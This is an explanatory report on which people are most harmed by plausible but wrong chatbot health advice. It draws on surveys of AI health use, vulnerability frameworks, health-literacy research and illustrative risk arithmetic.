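# Which users are most vulnerable to harm from plausible but wrong AI advice

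## What does it mean to be vulnerable to wrong advice?

Millions of people now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on large language models (LLMs), for advice about health, money and work. Some of this advice is wrong in ways that a layperson cannot easily see, and the same mistake can leave one person unharmed and put another in hospital. A person is vulnerable if a given piece of wrong advice is more likely to harm them than it is to harm the average person. Vulnerability may come from a lasting trait, such as kidney disease, or a temporary situation, such as the weeks after a bereavement. Identifying the most vulnerable users first requires defining wrong advice and explaining how it leads to harm.

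### Three ways for advice to be wrong

Advice is plausible but wrong when a layperson has no obvious reason to doubt it, yet it is false for everyone, unsafe for the particular person, or missing something essential. Tilton, Caplan and Cole (2025) give examples of all three in *Generative AI in consumer health*, a short review of chatbots in patient education. Models sometimes invent references or state medically unsound conclusions with great confidence. A frail elderly patient may receive advice suited to a young, active adult. An answer may also leave out red-flag symptoms, the warning signs that call for urgent care. The review is narrative and does not estimate how common each problem is.

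The distinction matters because different checks catch different errors. Someone who looks up a false claim on a health service's website has a fair chance of discovering that it is false. The same search won't help the frail patient, because the website will probably confirm advice that is sound for most people. The patient can catch the error only by knowing that their own case is an exception. When an answer is incomplete, checking each sentence turns up nothing false, and the reader would have to know already what is missing. So a user who is good at checking facts has decent protection against false claims, but much less against advice that is wrong for their case or leaves something out.

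Some advice is unsafe only for certain people. To assess such advice, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) propose a standard in *Safe for Whom?* called "user welfare safety", which is how safe advice is for an individual who acts on it, given that person's circumstances and vulnerabilities. They therefore rate answers for a described person as well as for a generic one.

Plausibility also depends on the reader. Tilton and colleagues include the line "People say ginger tea cures infections" among the sample chatbot answers they wrote to illustrate bad practice. Someone who grew up drinking ginger tea for every fever might find this plausible, though a nurse would dismiss it at once.

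### Five steps from a question to an injury

Before wrong advice can do serious harm, five things have to happen:

1. The person relies on the chatbot without another check, such as a doctor or a well-informed relative.
2. The chatbot gives a wrong answer.
3. The person fails to notice the error.
4. The person acts on the answer.
5. The action causes serious or lasting damage.

Acting on wrong advice can mean doing something harmful, as when a man replaced his table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT and poisoned himself. It can also mean delaying care, as when someone reads "wait and see" and waits. Tilton and colleagues list delayed care among the dangers of over-reliance, which means following a system's advice when it is wrong.

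Different traits affect different steps. People with no doctor or knowledgeable friend to ask are more likely to rely on advice without checking it. A complicated medical history gives the model more ways to go wrong, since chatbots vary widely in how they handle age, other illnesses and the goals of treatment. Knowing little about the subject makes an error harder to see. Pain or fear may push a person to act quickly, and frailty or lack of money makes the result worse. The same trait can also raise the risk in some ways and lower it in others. Someone who has lived with diabetes for twenty years asks harder questions and can be hurt more by a wrong answer, but has probably also learned to recognise bad advice about insulin.

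Which users are most vulnerable depends on whether one counts mistakes or injuries. A healthy student who believes nearly everything a chatbot produces will act on more wrong answers than a retired nurse on blood thinners who believes very little of it. But the nurse may need to follow only one wrong suggestion, such as taking ibuprofen for a sore knee, to end up with a serious bleed. In a study that measures only belief, the student will appear more vulnerable.

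In a hypothetical case that shows how the steps combine, users A and B both rely on a chatbot with no other check on its advice, and B does somewhat worse than A at each of the next three steps.

| | User A | User B | B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is wrong | 10% | 12% | 1.2 times |
| Chance of missing the error | 30% | 60% | 2 times |
| Chance of acting on the answer | 50% | 75% | 1.5 times |
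| Chance of all three | 1.5% | 5.4% | 3.6 times |

Over a thousand questions, A would act on about 15 wrong answers and B on about 54. No gap in the table is larger than a factor of two, but together the gaps multiply to 3.6. If B is also frail enough that a wrong action is twice as likely to do lasting damage, B would be harmed this way about 7.2 times as often as A.

In this example, improving B's ability to spot errors would help more than improving the model's accuracy for B. If B learned to spot errors as well as A does, B's figure would fall from 5.4% to 2.7%. If the model became as accurate for B as it is for A, the figure would fall only to 4.5%. With other invented numbers the order could reverse, so the most useful help for a real group depends heavily on the step at which it differs from everyone else.

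How often people ask also matters. If A asks the chatbot 36 questions a year and B asks ten, each can expect to act on about one wrong answer every two years. *Exploring layers of vulnerability during COVID-19* (Tran, Duwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change treats risk as a function of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. For chatbots, the wrong answer is the hazard and unchecked reliance is the exposure. Vulnerability in the strict sense covers what happens after the wrong answer arrives, so a heavy user may be at high risk without being especially vulnerable.

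### When the steps are not independent

Multiplying the figures is exact only if each one takes the earlier steps into account. B's 60% has to be the chance of missing an error when the answer is wrong, and the 75% has to be the chance of acting on a wrong answer after missing the error. A researcher who takes an error rate, a rate of belief and a willingness to act from three separate studies does not have such figures. Multiplying them assumes that the steps are independent, which they probably are not.

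Multiplying a group's averages understates its risk when weaknesses cluster in the same people. Suppose B is a group rather than one person, and 12%, 60% and 75% are its averages. Half of its members might have figures of 18%, 90% and 95%, and the other half 6%, 30% and 55%. Each person in the first half then has a 15.4% chance of acting on a wrong answer, and each person in the second half a 1.0% chance. The group's average is therefore 8.2%, but multiplying the averages gives 5.4%. The product is too high if the weaknesses offset each other, for instance because the people who get the worst answers are also the most suspicious.

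In this version, half of group B is safer than user A, so anyone who judged risk by group membership would worry about the wrong person half the time.

### Labels and layers

Long before chatbots existed, research ethics guidelines named certain groups as vulnerable and asked ethics committees to give them special protection. *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability* (Palk, Bitta and colleagues, 2020) examines one such group, psychiatric inpatients, whom genetic studies sometimes exclude, partly on the assumption that they cannot give proper consent. People with schizophrenia score worse on average on tests of decision-making capacity, but many score about as well as people without the disorder. Some outpatients may also at times be less capable than some inpatients. Researchers who exclude all inpatients don't test whether any of them can consent.

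In *Identifying and evaluating layers of vulnerability*, the bioethicist Florencia Luna (2019) develops a view she first set out a decade earlier. She argues that people have layers of vulnerability, which depend on their surroundings and can be acquired or lost one at a time, rather than belonging to a vulnerable kind. *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration* takes up her example of a woman who is not vulnerable simply because she is a woman, but becomes so in a country that restricts women's reproductive rights, and more so if she is also poor and cannot read.

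A layer in this sense is a disposition, like the brittleness of glass. It does harm only when triggered by what Luna calls a stimulus condition. Some layers, which she calls cascade layers, create new layers or worsen existing ones. Palk and colleagues describe a student whose undiagnosed psychiatric disorder makes it hard to study. She fails and has to leave university, her symptoms get worse, and her relationships suffer in turn. Palk and colleagues turn Luna's account into a procedure for ethics committees, in which the committee lists the layers, ranks them by how bad and how likely the harm would be, looks for whatever would trigger them, and gives priority to cascade layers.

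A person's poor grasp of medicine can do no harm for years, until a chatbot gives them a wrong answer about a drug. Wrong advice can also make a person more vulnerable. Someone who follows it might fall ill, lose income, become unable to afford a doctor and so rely on the chatbot more than before.

Tran and colleagues applied Luna's idea of layers to 93 interviews with people in Indonesia, Nepal and Vietnam during the COVID-19 pandemic. They found that strict public-health measures had worsened existing vulnerabilities and created new ones, such as stigma, while personal and collective protective factors softened the effects. They recommend that assessments look for likely triggers and local conditions instead of relying on groups. But they chose the cases they present to illustrate Luna's concepts, so the study shows that the concepts describe people's real circumstances but leaves open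 whether they predict harm better than a list of groups would.

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) apply Luna's argument to chatbots in *Situating Vulnerability*. They point out that a list of vulnerable groups has no natural end and that its entries overlap. For example, they ask which rule should apply to a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. Vulnerability also changes faster than anyone can update a list, since a person who was fine in January may be vulnerable by March after a diagnosis, a divorce or a lost job. The same person can also be more vulnerable in some areas than in others, so someone who is hard to mislead about facts may still become unhealthily attached to a chatbot.

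They still treat group membership as one reason among several to expect a higher risk. For children, it may be the only warning available, because the danger often leaves no trace in the conversation. They write mainly about emotional harm from chatbots that behave like companions. The case for considering group membership looks even stronger for wrong medical advice, because some layers of vulnerability, such as failing kidneys, hardly change from month to month.

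### The four drivers

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates banks, insurers and other financial firms, applies the same idea in its *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021). The guidance defines a vulnerable customer as someone who, because of personal circumstances, is "especially susceptible to harm", particularly when a firm does not take appropriate care. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on how the firm behaves, much as a chatbot user's vulnerability depends partly on the chatbot's accuracy, which the user can't control.

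The FCA describes vulnerability as a spectrum of risk that includes everyone, and names four drivers that move people along it. Health covers illness and disability, including addiction and mental health conditions. Life events include bereavement, job loss, relationship breakdown and new caring duties. Resilience is the ability to withstand financial or emotional shocks, and the FCA counts low savings and little access to help as signs of low resilience. Capability covers knowledge and confidence with money, as well as literacy, English and digital skills. The added risk may be brief, as with a hospital stay, or last for years, as with long-term unemployment.

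The drivers come from finance, but they fit the five steps fairly well. Poor health mostly makes the damage worse. Weak resilience does too, and it also removes the check when it means having nobody to ask. Low capability makes errors harder to notice. Life events probably affect noticing and acting at the same time. The FCA lists stress, time pressure and preoccupation among their effects, and adds that people under stress often become more reckless. The steps can therefore be dependent within a single person, because the same user may read less carefully and act sooner on a bad night.

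In February 2020, 46% of UK adults had at least one characteristic of vulnerability as the FCA defines it, and by October, during the pandemic, 53% did. A description that fits half the population cannot identify the people at greatest risk, and the FCA doesn't expect it to. It says that many people with these characteristics will never come to harm, and it advises firms to avoid the word "vulnerable" with customers and to ask what a given customer might be vulnerable to. Luna rejects taxonomies as a way of analysing vulnerability, which would rule out the FCA's four drivers. Palk and colleagues use such lists as a first step in finding a person's layers of vulnerability, which seems the sensible use for them.

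### Health literacy

The medical counterpart of the FCA's capability driver is health literacy, the ability to find, understand, judge and use health information. Nutbeam and Lloyd (2020), in *Understanding and Responding to Health Literacy as a Social Determinant of Health*, find that almost all definitions share this core. Following Nutbeam's earlier work, they divide health literacy into three levels. Functional health literacy is enough to obtain relevant information and follow set instructions, such as how to take a medicine. Interactive health literacy lets people draw meaning from different sources, ask for more information, and apply what they learn as circumstances change. Critical health literacy lets them analyse information from many sources and use it to gain more control over their lives and health.

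The levels should differ in how well they protect people from wrong advice, though this is an inference that Nutbeam and Lloyd do not test. Functional skills help a person follow instructions, whether the instructions are good or bad. Interactive skills include applying general information to one's own situation, so they should help with advice that is unsafe only for some people. Doubting a confident, well-written answer takes critical skills. A test of whether someone can read a medicine label may therefore be a poor predictor of whether they would catch a chatbot's mistake.

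Health literacy depends on the setting as well as the person. Nutbeam and Lloyd note that even a highly skilled person may struggle to use those skills in a strange hospital or in front of an intimidating doctor. Every national survey they know of has found lower health literacy among people with other social and economic disadvantages, and people with more education and income tend to have better access to information and more resources for acting on it. People who have trouble noticing errors therefore often also have trouble getting a second opinion or absorbing a loss, so for real groups the clustered version of B's arithmetic is likely to be closer to the truth than the simple product.

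## Who turns to chatbots for health advice, and who has no one to check it with?

Relying on a chatbot without checking its advice elsewhere is the first of the five steps from a question to an injury. Whether someone does this depends partly on temperament, but also on whether they have a doctor to call, the money to pay one, or a relative who is a nurse. Polls from 2026 give a fairly good picture of who asks chatbots about health, but much less information about who has nobody else to ask.

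### Who asks

About a third of American adults use chatbots for health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports 34%, from a Pew Research Center survey. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found 32% in a poll that ended in March. In a second poll in May, KFF (2026) found that 29% used AI for health at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Other pollsters got quite different results. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports 25%, from a Gallup survey, and Verasight's *Nearly half of Americans didn't use any AI health tools* reports 52%.

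| Poll | Dates | Adults surveyed | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kikuchi and colleagues (Pew) | June 2026 | 3,488 | Ever using a chatbot for any of eight health reasons | 34% |
| KFF, second poll | May 2026 | 2,480 | Using AI for health information at least monthly | 29% |
| KFF, first poll | February–March 2026 | 1,343 | Seeking physical or mental health advice from AI in the past year | 32% |
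| Raynes and Maese (Gallup) | October–December 2025 | Over 5,500 | Having used AI for health information or advice | 25% |
| Verasight | June 2025 | 490 | Using AI for health information in the past year | 52% |

Verasight's poll and KFF's first poll both asked about the past year, but the earlier one produced a much higher figure even though use was rising. Differences in wording and in who agrees to take part can evidently change the overall figure by 20 points, so comparisons between groups within one poll are more useful than any poll's overall figure. *Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI widely released Health in ChatGPT, which can draw on a user's medical records, in the United States in July 2026, after all five polls.

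The polls define "use" broadly. Pew Research Center (2026) asked the 1,919 respondents who use chatbots whether they "ever use" them for each of eight reasons, such as working out the cause of a symptom or understanding lab results. One yes was enough to count as use, so someone who once asked about a blood test counts the same as someone who asks about chest pain every night. The polls probably also miss some use, since many search engines now put an AI summary above their results and people may read it without thinking of it as AI.

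In the Pew survey, younger, more educated and higher-income adults are more likely to use chatbots for health advice. 44% of adults under 30 do so, compared with 17% of those 65 and over. The share is 44% among college graduates and 23% among people with no education beyond high school, and 48% in the upper income tier and 28% in the lower. By ethnicity, it is 56% among Asian adults (English speakers only), 39% among Hispanic adults, 35% among Black adults and 29% among White adults. KFF's May poll found less variation, with about three in ten using AI monthly across income and education groups.

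*Influencing public acceptance of artificial intelligence (AI) in healthcare delivery* reports a regression in which income did not reliably predict whether people used AI for health. In the same sample, people with a high school education or less were less likely to use AI at all (47% against 60%) and more likely to have difficulty with printed health information (30% against 13%). So the people who struggle most with health information do not seem to be the heaviest users, which gives them some protection for now. That may not last for older people, who are more often frail, because NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* finds the biggest recent increases in use among first-time users and adults aged 45 and older.

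### Use is not dependence

Here, a person depends on a chatbot if its answer is the only one they will get before they act. Most users do not. Among people Gallup surveyed who had asked AI about health in the past 30 days, 59% had used it for research before seeing a doctor and 56% had done so after. In KFF's March poll, 65% of users said wanting quick information was a major reason for their use, 19% said the same about being unable to afford a provider, and 18% about having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment.

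These minorities are concentrated among the young and the poor. In KFF's poll, 38% of users under 30 said that lacking a provider or being unable to get an appointment was a major reason, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over. Cost was a major reason for 32% of users with household incomes below $40,000. Gallup found that 32% of recent users in households earning under $24,000 had turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more. Richer Americans are somewhat more likely to use chatbots for health, but Pew's figures put the difference at less than two to one. That is too small to offset the sixteen-to-one gap in Gallup's figures, so among all Americans, not just users, poorer people must be far more likely to ask a chatbot because they cannot afford a doctor.

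KFF found that uninsured adults were more likely than insured adults to have asked AI about their mental health (30% against 14%), but found no difference for physical health. Texas 2036, a policy group that reproduces KFF's data, reports that 40% of uninsured adults and 31% of insured adults had asked about at least one of the two. Black (21%) and Hispanic (19%) adults were also more likely than White adults (12%) to ask about mental health. KFF warns that young and Hispanic adults are more often uninsured, so simple percentages cannot separate the effects of age, ethnicity and insurance.

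Even where care is free at the point of use, people still have to wait for it. Healthwatch England, which collects patients' views of the National Health Service (NHS), reviewed public feedback from 2025. The reasons it found for turning to AI included waits for family doctors, the NHS 111 helpline and physiotherapy (Pennell, 2026, *AI- CA Views*, a presentation to a citizens' assembly). People who have seen a doctor may also lack a usable second opinion. In *Health-Related Generative AI Use Alongside and Beyond Professional Care*, a study of Reddit posts, one user had left an emergency department "with zero idea what to do next" and asked ChatGPT to explain the tests.

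### Who goes without a professional's opinion

In KFF's March poll, 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42% of those who had asked about their mental health. Skipping the follow-up was not always risky, since many questions about sore throats or vitamins don't need a doctor.

Young adults who ask AI about their physical health are less likely than users overall to follow up with a professional. KFF reports that 36% of all adults under 30 had asked AI about their physical health, and that 21% had asked and not followed up. That means about 58% of young users did not follow up, compared with 42% of users of all ages. For mental health, about 57% of young users did not follow up, which is almost the same as the share for all ages. Young adults are healthier on average and may have had less need of a doctor, but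 they are also the age group most likely to say they have no provider.

Gallup asked a narrower question. West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* reports that 14% of recent users said that, because of advice from AI, they "did not go see a healthcare provider" they otherwise would have seen. Gallup projects this to 14 million adults, which is hard to reconcile with its other results. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) equates the 25% who have used AI for health with just over 66 million people, and 14% of that is about 9 million. The question was answered by 2,407 people, more than two-fifths of the whole sample, so Gallup may have counted many people outside the 25% as recent users, such as those who read AI summaries in web searches. The percentage is more reliable than the projected total.

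Surveys elsewhere have found similar results. *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (Duffy, Clark and MacAskill, 2026) reports that 15% of the public had used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a family doctor or another NHS service. Focaldata surveyed 2,093 adults for the study in March, according to Research Live's *Seventh of the public using AI for health advice*. King's Health Partners (2026), one of the bodies behind the study, reports that 21% of those who had sought health advice from AI had decided against seeing a professional because of something a chatbot told them. In Saudi Arabia, *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence* found that 22% of respondents had postponed a visit because AI reassured them, while 25% had sought care because AI recommended it.

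The evidence doesn't clearly show whether cost, insurance or waiting times predict who acts on chatbot advice without consulting a professional, though the reasons people give might suggest they do. KFF breaks down follow-up by age, not by income or insurance, and Raynes and Maese give only an overall figure for skipped visits. In the British survey, 25% of those who turned to chatbots said long NHS waits were a reason, according to IET's *One in seven turning to AI chatbots for health advice*. Larger shares cited convenience (46%), curiosity (45%) or doubt about whether the problem was serious enough for a doctor (39%).

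Gallup's question also leaves out the people with the least access to care. Someone who could never have afforded the visit did not skip "a provider they otherwise would have seen", so they should answer no, even if they followed the chatbot's advice with nobody to correct it. Counting only skipped visits therefore tends to make people with good access look like the ones at risk.

### What a second opinion can stop

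In the earlier example, users A and B had no outside check, and A followed a wrong answer 1.5% of the time and B 5.4%. Suppose B now shows every answer to a pharmacist who catches three errors in four, and B accepts the corrections. B would then follow a wrong answer about 1.4% of the time, slightly less often than A. With these invented numbers, one good outside check makes up for all of B's disadvantages. If B showed the pharmacist only half the answers, the rate would be 3.4%, and it would be higher still if B checked the answers that looked odd and trusted the ones that looked fine.

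Checking with another person is especially useful for catching errors that fact-checking misses. A pharmacist with the prescription record can see that ibuprofen is dangerous for a customer on blood thinners. A daughter with no medical training may remember that her father's kidneys are failing, which he forgot to mention to the chatbot. Relatives are probably less helpful when the whole family believes the same false claim.

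People who lack this check may also be more inclined to believe what they read. NORC found slightly higher trust in AI health information among adults without regular access to care. In a KFF poll, people without a trusted provider were more likely to believe or lean towards common vaccine myths, as were people who used AI or social media for health information at least weekly. Neither result shows what causes what, since distrust of doctors could lead someone both to avoid them and to believe the myths.

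A doctor can correct wrong AI advice only if the patient mentions it before acting and is willing to give it up. A 75-year-old man in Seattle died of a treatable leukaemia after reportedly refusing treatment because AI-generated material wrongly suggested that he had a rare complication, according to Scientific American's *A third of Americans say they've asked AI*. He had access to care but preferred the AI-generated opinion. In the Saudi survey, 66% of the 383 people who answered a question about their doctor's view of AI had not told a professional that they used it.

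### Is a chatbot better than nothing?

This suggests that people without access to care are among the most exposed to wrong advice. One objection is that they have no doctor for the chatbot to replace. Laura Adams, an adviser to the US National Academy of Medicine, told Scientific American that chatbots should be compared with the care people can actually get, which may be none. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, goes further. In *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026), he calls the advice "substantially better than nothing" and better than a second cousin's.

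The argument is a good one, as an invented example shows. Ten uninsured people all need treatment soon, and four of them would seek it unprompted. A chatbot persuades half of the other six to go, but wrongly reassures one of the four, who then stays at home. The total rises from four to six. In a group of ten insured people with the same need, eight would have gone anyway. At the same rates, the chatbot adds one person and removes two, so the total falls to seven. The chatbot is no more accurate for the uninsured group, but it helps them because fewer of them would have sought care without it.

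It is uncertain how closely real chatbots resemble this one. The Saudi figures are close to balanced, with 25% prompted to seek care and 22% reassured into waiting, but they don't measure how ill these people were, and one missed emergency could outweigh many useful visits. Riddle describes a test using written medical scenarios in which the AI treated 52% of emergencies as less serious than they were. OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect how people use ChatGPT.

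Doing nothing is also a better alternative to a chatbot than it sounds. Most minor illnesses get better by themselves, and someone who wants to eat less salt but does nothing about it will not poison themselves with sodium bromide. People without a doctor usually do something, though. In KFF's March poll, 68% of adults had used a search engine for health information in the past year. In an earlier Pew survey of 5,111 adults, 66% got health information at least sometimes from people with similar health problems, according to Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information*. So for many people, a chatbot should be compared with a web search and a friend who has had the same illness. Even if the chatbot correctly advises seeing a doctor, an uninsured person may be unable to pay for the visit.

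Even if Adams and Wachter are right, underserved users can benefit most from chatbots overall and still suffer more from each wrong answer. The "better than nothing" argument is about the combined effect of good and bad answers. It is a strong reason not to tell people without doctors to avoid chatbots, but it is no reason to expect a mistake to harm them less.

### What would show the net effect

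More polls of this kind won't settle the matter. In Gallup's survey, 11% of recent users said AI had recommended something they believed was unsafe. Those users had noticed a problem, whereas plausible but wrong advice does harm when nobody notices the error. Satisfaction is also a poor guide. In KFF's survey, 92% of people who used AI for physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers, and they might well include people who had been falsely reassured. Polls also miss people who have died or are too ill to answer. Kikuchi and colleagues put the cumulative response rate for Pew's panel at 3%, and although weighting corrects for known differences such as age, it may not correct for how cautious people are about their health. KFF's findings on AI users come from 458 people, too few to learn much about the uninsured among them.

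Cait DesRoches, who runs OpenNotes, a nonprofit that promotes patients' access to their records, told Scientific American that she doesn't think anyone knows how well chatbots work "for average patients". An Oxford trial that compared chatbot users with a control group gives better evidence on this than any poll, but its participants worked through invented cases, not their own illnesses.

In a better test, researchers would recruit people who are uninsured or on a waiting list and record who has a doctor, pharmacist or relative to consult. They would then randomly assign each person a chatbot or help with ordinary web searching, and follow their medical records for a year or more, counting late diagnoses, emergency admissions and deaths. Because serious harm is rare, the trial would need roughly 7,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in its rate from 1.0% to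 1.5%, at the usual 5% significance level.

Half of American adults now use chatbots, so researchers could hardly stop a comparison group from using them. They could instead offer free access and some training to a random half of the participants, then compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not. The two halves would differ less in chatbot use than if the comparison group used none, so the trial would need to be even larger.

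## Does low health literacy make people believe false health information?

Someone with no doctor or well-informed relative to ask has to judge a chatbot's answer alone, and health literacy seems to be the skill they need. In most studies, people with lower health literacy believe more false health claims, but the link is modest and it is unclear how much of it comes from literacy itself. This is partly because researchers measure health literacy in two quite different ways.

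### Tests and self-ratings

Performance tests score how well people do a task. The Test of Functional Health Literacy in Adults (TOFHLA) uses hospital materials such as appointment slips and prescription labels, and the Newest Vital Sign uses an ice cream nutrition label. In self-ratings, people instead report how well they cope. In the eHealth Literacy Scale (eHEALS), they rate their agreement with eight statements about finding and using health information online. In the European Health Literacy Surveys (HLS), they rate how easy or difficult they find various tasks (twelve in the short form).

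| Measure | Type | Sample item, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| TOFHLA | Test | You must take one tablet every six hours. If you take the first at 7 a.m., when is the next one due? |
| Newest Vital Sign | Test | How many calories will you eat if you finish the whole tub? |
| eHEALS | Self-rating | Do you agree that you can tell good online health resources from bad ones? |
| HLS, short form | Self-rating | How easy is it for you to act on advice from your doctor or pharmacist? |

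Self-rated and actual health literacy can differ because people don't always know how well they judge health information. A careful reader who has seen health websites contradict each other may find them hard to judge, while someone who believes the first page they open may find it very easy. The careful reader is probably the better judge but gets the lower self-rated score. *Examining the Interaction Between Medical Information Seeking Online and Understanding* cites work by Neter and Brainin in which the two measures correlated only moderately, so one is a poor substitute for the other.

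Neither type directly tests whether a person would doubt a false claim, though one question in the Newest Vital Sign comes closer. It asks people to imagine that they are allergic to peanuts, among other things, and to decide from a label whether they could safely eat an ice cream. They have to spot peanut oil in the ingredients, which is much like noticing that ordinary advice would be unsafe for them.

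### Who has low health literacy?

In 2003 the US government gave adults health-related reading and arithmetic tasks as part of its National Assessment of Adult Literacy. About 14% scored "below basic" and another 22% "basic". *Low Health Literacy and Health Outcomes* (Berkman, Sheridan and colleagues, 2011) put the number of American adults with limited health literacy at about 80 million. Limited health literacy is more common among people who are elderly, poor, from ethnic minorities or without a high school education.

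M-POHL, a World Health Organization network, ran the European survey of 2019–2021, known as HLS19, in 17 countries. About 13% of respondents had inadequate health literacy, 33% problematic, 40% sufficient and 15% excellent, according to the Nordic Welfare Centre's *Health literacy affects health in many ways*. People fall into the lowest group if they rate about half or more of the survey's tasks as difficult. The European total of 46% in the bottom two groups isn't directly comparable with the American 36%, because the American figure comes from a test and the European one from self-ratings.

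Survey results also depend on which tasks the questions cover. In a 2026 Latvian survey described by the FREE Network, a group of economic research institutes, 34% of people had inadequate health literacy and 42% had problematic health literacy on questions about using information on diet, exercise and other healthy habits.

CUNY SPH's *Digital health literacy higher in lower-income countries, 30-country survey finds* (2026) describes a survey of 31,000 adults in which digital health literacy was highest in low- and middle-income countries. The survey method may explain this. An online survey in Nigeria or Pakistan mainly reaches people who are comfortable online, and if respondents rated themselves, as is usual in such surveys, the scores partly reflect confidence. More than 75% of respondents in China, India, Pakistan and Indonesia were likely to accept AI-generated health information,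 compared with 58% overall. If the high literacy scores there partly reflect overconfidence, that willingness is concerning.

### Literacy and health

Berkman and colleagues reviewed 96 studies of health literacy and numeracy, leaving out any that relied on self-ratings. They graded the evidence for each outcome by how confident they were that it reflected a real effect.

The reviewers had high confidence in only one link, between low health literacy and death among elderly people. In one group of American Medicare patients, the death rate was 52% higher among those with inadequate literacy than among those with adequate literacy, after adjustment for illness, physical functioning and lifestyle. In another group, from Pittsburgh and Memphis, the rate was 75% higher for people with limited literacy. The reviewers found moderate evidence that people with low literacy have more hospital stays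 and emergency visits, get fewer mammograms and flu vaccinations, and make more mistakes with labels and medicines. For many other outcomes, including healthy habits and control of diabetes and blood pressure, the studies conflicted.

Patients with low literacy did worse when researchers asked them to show how they would take their medicines, but studies of whether such patients stick to their treatment gave inconsistent results. Understanding an instruction evidently does not guarantee that someone will follow it, and people may also understand bad instructions without following them.

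These findings are weak evidence about belief in false claims, because a person who misreads a pill bottle can be harmed by accurate information. They are more relevant to how much harm a mistake does. Elderly people with low health literacy are already more likely to end up in hospital or die, so a chatbot's mistake about a drug is probably more dangerous for them.

### Judging what is online

*Low Health Literacy and Evaluation of Online Health Information* (Diviani, van den Putte and colleagues, 2015) reviews 38 studies of whether people with low literacy are worse at judging health websites. Only four of the studies measured health literacy, and most used education as a stand-in.

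The most direct evidence comes from a study by Benotsch and colleagues of 324 people with HIV in Atlanta. Participants rated a page from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and another promoting an unfounded cure for AIDS. Those who scored lower on the TOFHLA, a health literacy test, rated the false cure page higher and the journal page lower than other participants did. Less educated participants also rated the false cure page higher, but they rated the journal page about the same as everyone else.

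Six of the nine studies that looked at education and the ability to evaluate online information found that more educated people scored higher. However, four of those six used eHEALS or items from it, which measure how capable people feel, so they are weaker evidence that educated people are better at evaluating information. All 38 studies were observational, and Diviani and colleagues rate the quality of the evidence as low.

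In ten of 17 studies, less educated people trusted online health information less, while two found the opposite. The only study to compare trust with measured health literacy found no relationship. Diviani and colleagues conclude that people with low literacy or related skills tend to be worse at judging online information and to trust it less.

People who are poor at telling true claims from false ones may still believe few false claims if they distrust most of what they read. *Susceptibility to Online Misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of 31 experiments with 11,561 participants, therefore distinguishes between the ability to tell true news from false and a general tendency to call news true. Suppose one reader accepts eight of ten true claims and four of ten false ones, while a more suspicious reader accepts four of the true claims and three of the false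 ones. The suspicious reader is much worse at telling them apart but believes fewer false claims. However, this reader also rejects most of the good advice. If most of a chatbot's answers are right, missing that advice could do more harm than the suspicion prevents.

### Four explanations for believing false claims

Scherer, McPhetres and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is Susceptible to Online Health Misinformation?*, tested four competing explanations for why people might believe false health claims: they lack knowledge or skill, the claims fit their existing attitudes, they distrust medicine or science, or they don't think carefully. The researchers showed 923 Americans aged 40 to 80 24 real social media posts about statins (drugs that lower cholesterol), cancer treatment and the HPV vaccine. Doctors on the team judged half the posts to be false or mostly false. Participants rated each post's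 accuracy on a four-point scale.

People who believed false posts about one topic usually believed them about the others too, with correlations of about 0.70. Having cancer or high cholesterol made little difference, although people taking statins were less likely to believe false posts about statins.

The table shows how belief in the false posts changes, in standard deviations, when a trait rises by one standard deviation and the other measured traits stay the same. Negative numbers mean less belief.

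| Trait | Statins | Cancer | HPV vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health literacy | −0.14 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| Education | −0.14 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Trust in the health care system | −0.14 | −0.17 | −0.10 |
| Positive attitude to alternative medicine | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Preference for more medical treatment | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Reflective thinking | −0.05 | −0.14 | −0.10 |

These effects are small. A person one standard deviation lower in health literacy would rate the false statin posts about 0.09 points higher on the four-point scale, compared with an average gap of 0.52 points between true and false statin posts. Education, literacy, trust and attitudes to alternative medicine together accounted for 19% of the variation in belief, and everything else the researchers measured added 8%. The remaining 73% includes random noise and anything they did not measure.

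The study may understate the role of literacy. Scherer and colleagues measured it with two self-rating questions, and the average score was 4.56 out of 5, which leaves little room to distinguish good readers from excellent ones. Answers to the two questions correlated at only 0.31, so by the standard formula about half the variation in the combined score is noise.

Attitudes to alternative medicine had the largest effect, but this probably depends on the choice of posts. Scherer and colleagues point out that many of the false posts promoted unproven alternative therapies or wrongly criticised standard ones. A chatbot that tells someone on blood thinners to take ibuprofen wrongly recommends a standard drug. A fondness for herbal remedies would not make that advice more convincing, and distrust of standard drugs might even protect the user. People who generally want more treatment could be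 more at risk from such advice. They also believed more of the false posts, although the researchers had predicted the opposite.

Nan, Wang and Thier (2022) reviewed 61 studies in *Why do people believe health misinformation and who is at risk?* They found that subject knowledge, literacy, numeracy, analytical thinking and trust in science generally gave people strong resistance to false claims, while people inclined to conspiracy thinking, religious people and conservatives were more susceptible. Nan and colleagues attribute these results to people's ability and motivation to reason.

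The review's demographic findings look less secure. It reports that older and more educated people were less susceptible and racial minorities were more susceptible. But *Engagement With and Use of Health Information on Social Media*, a survey of Latino Americans, describes the review's results for age, education, sex and income as mixed.

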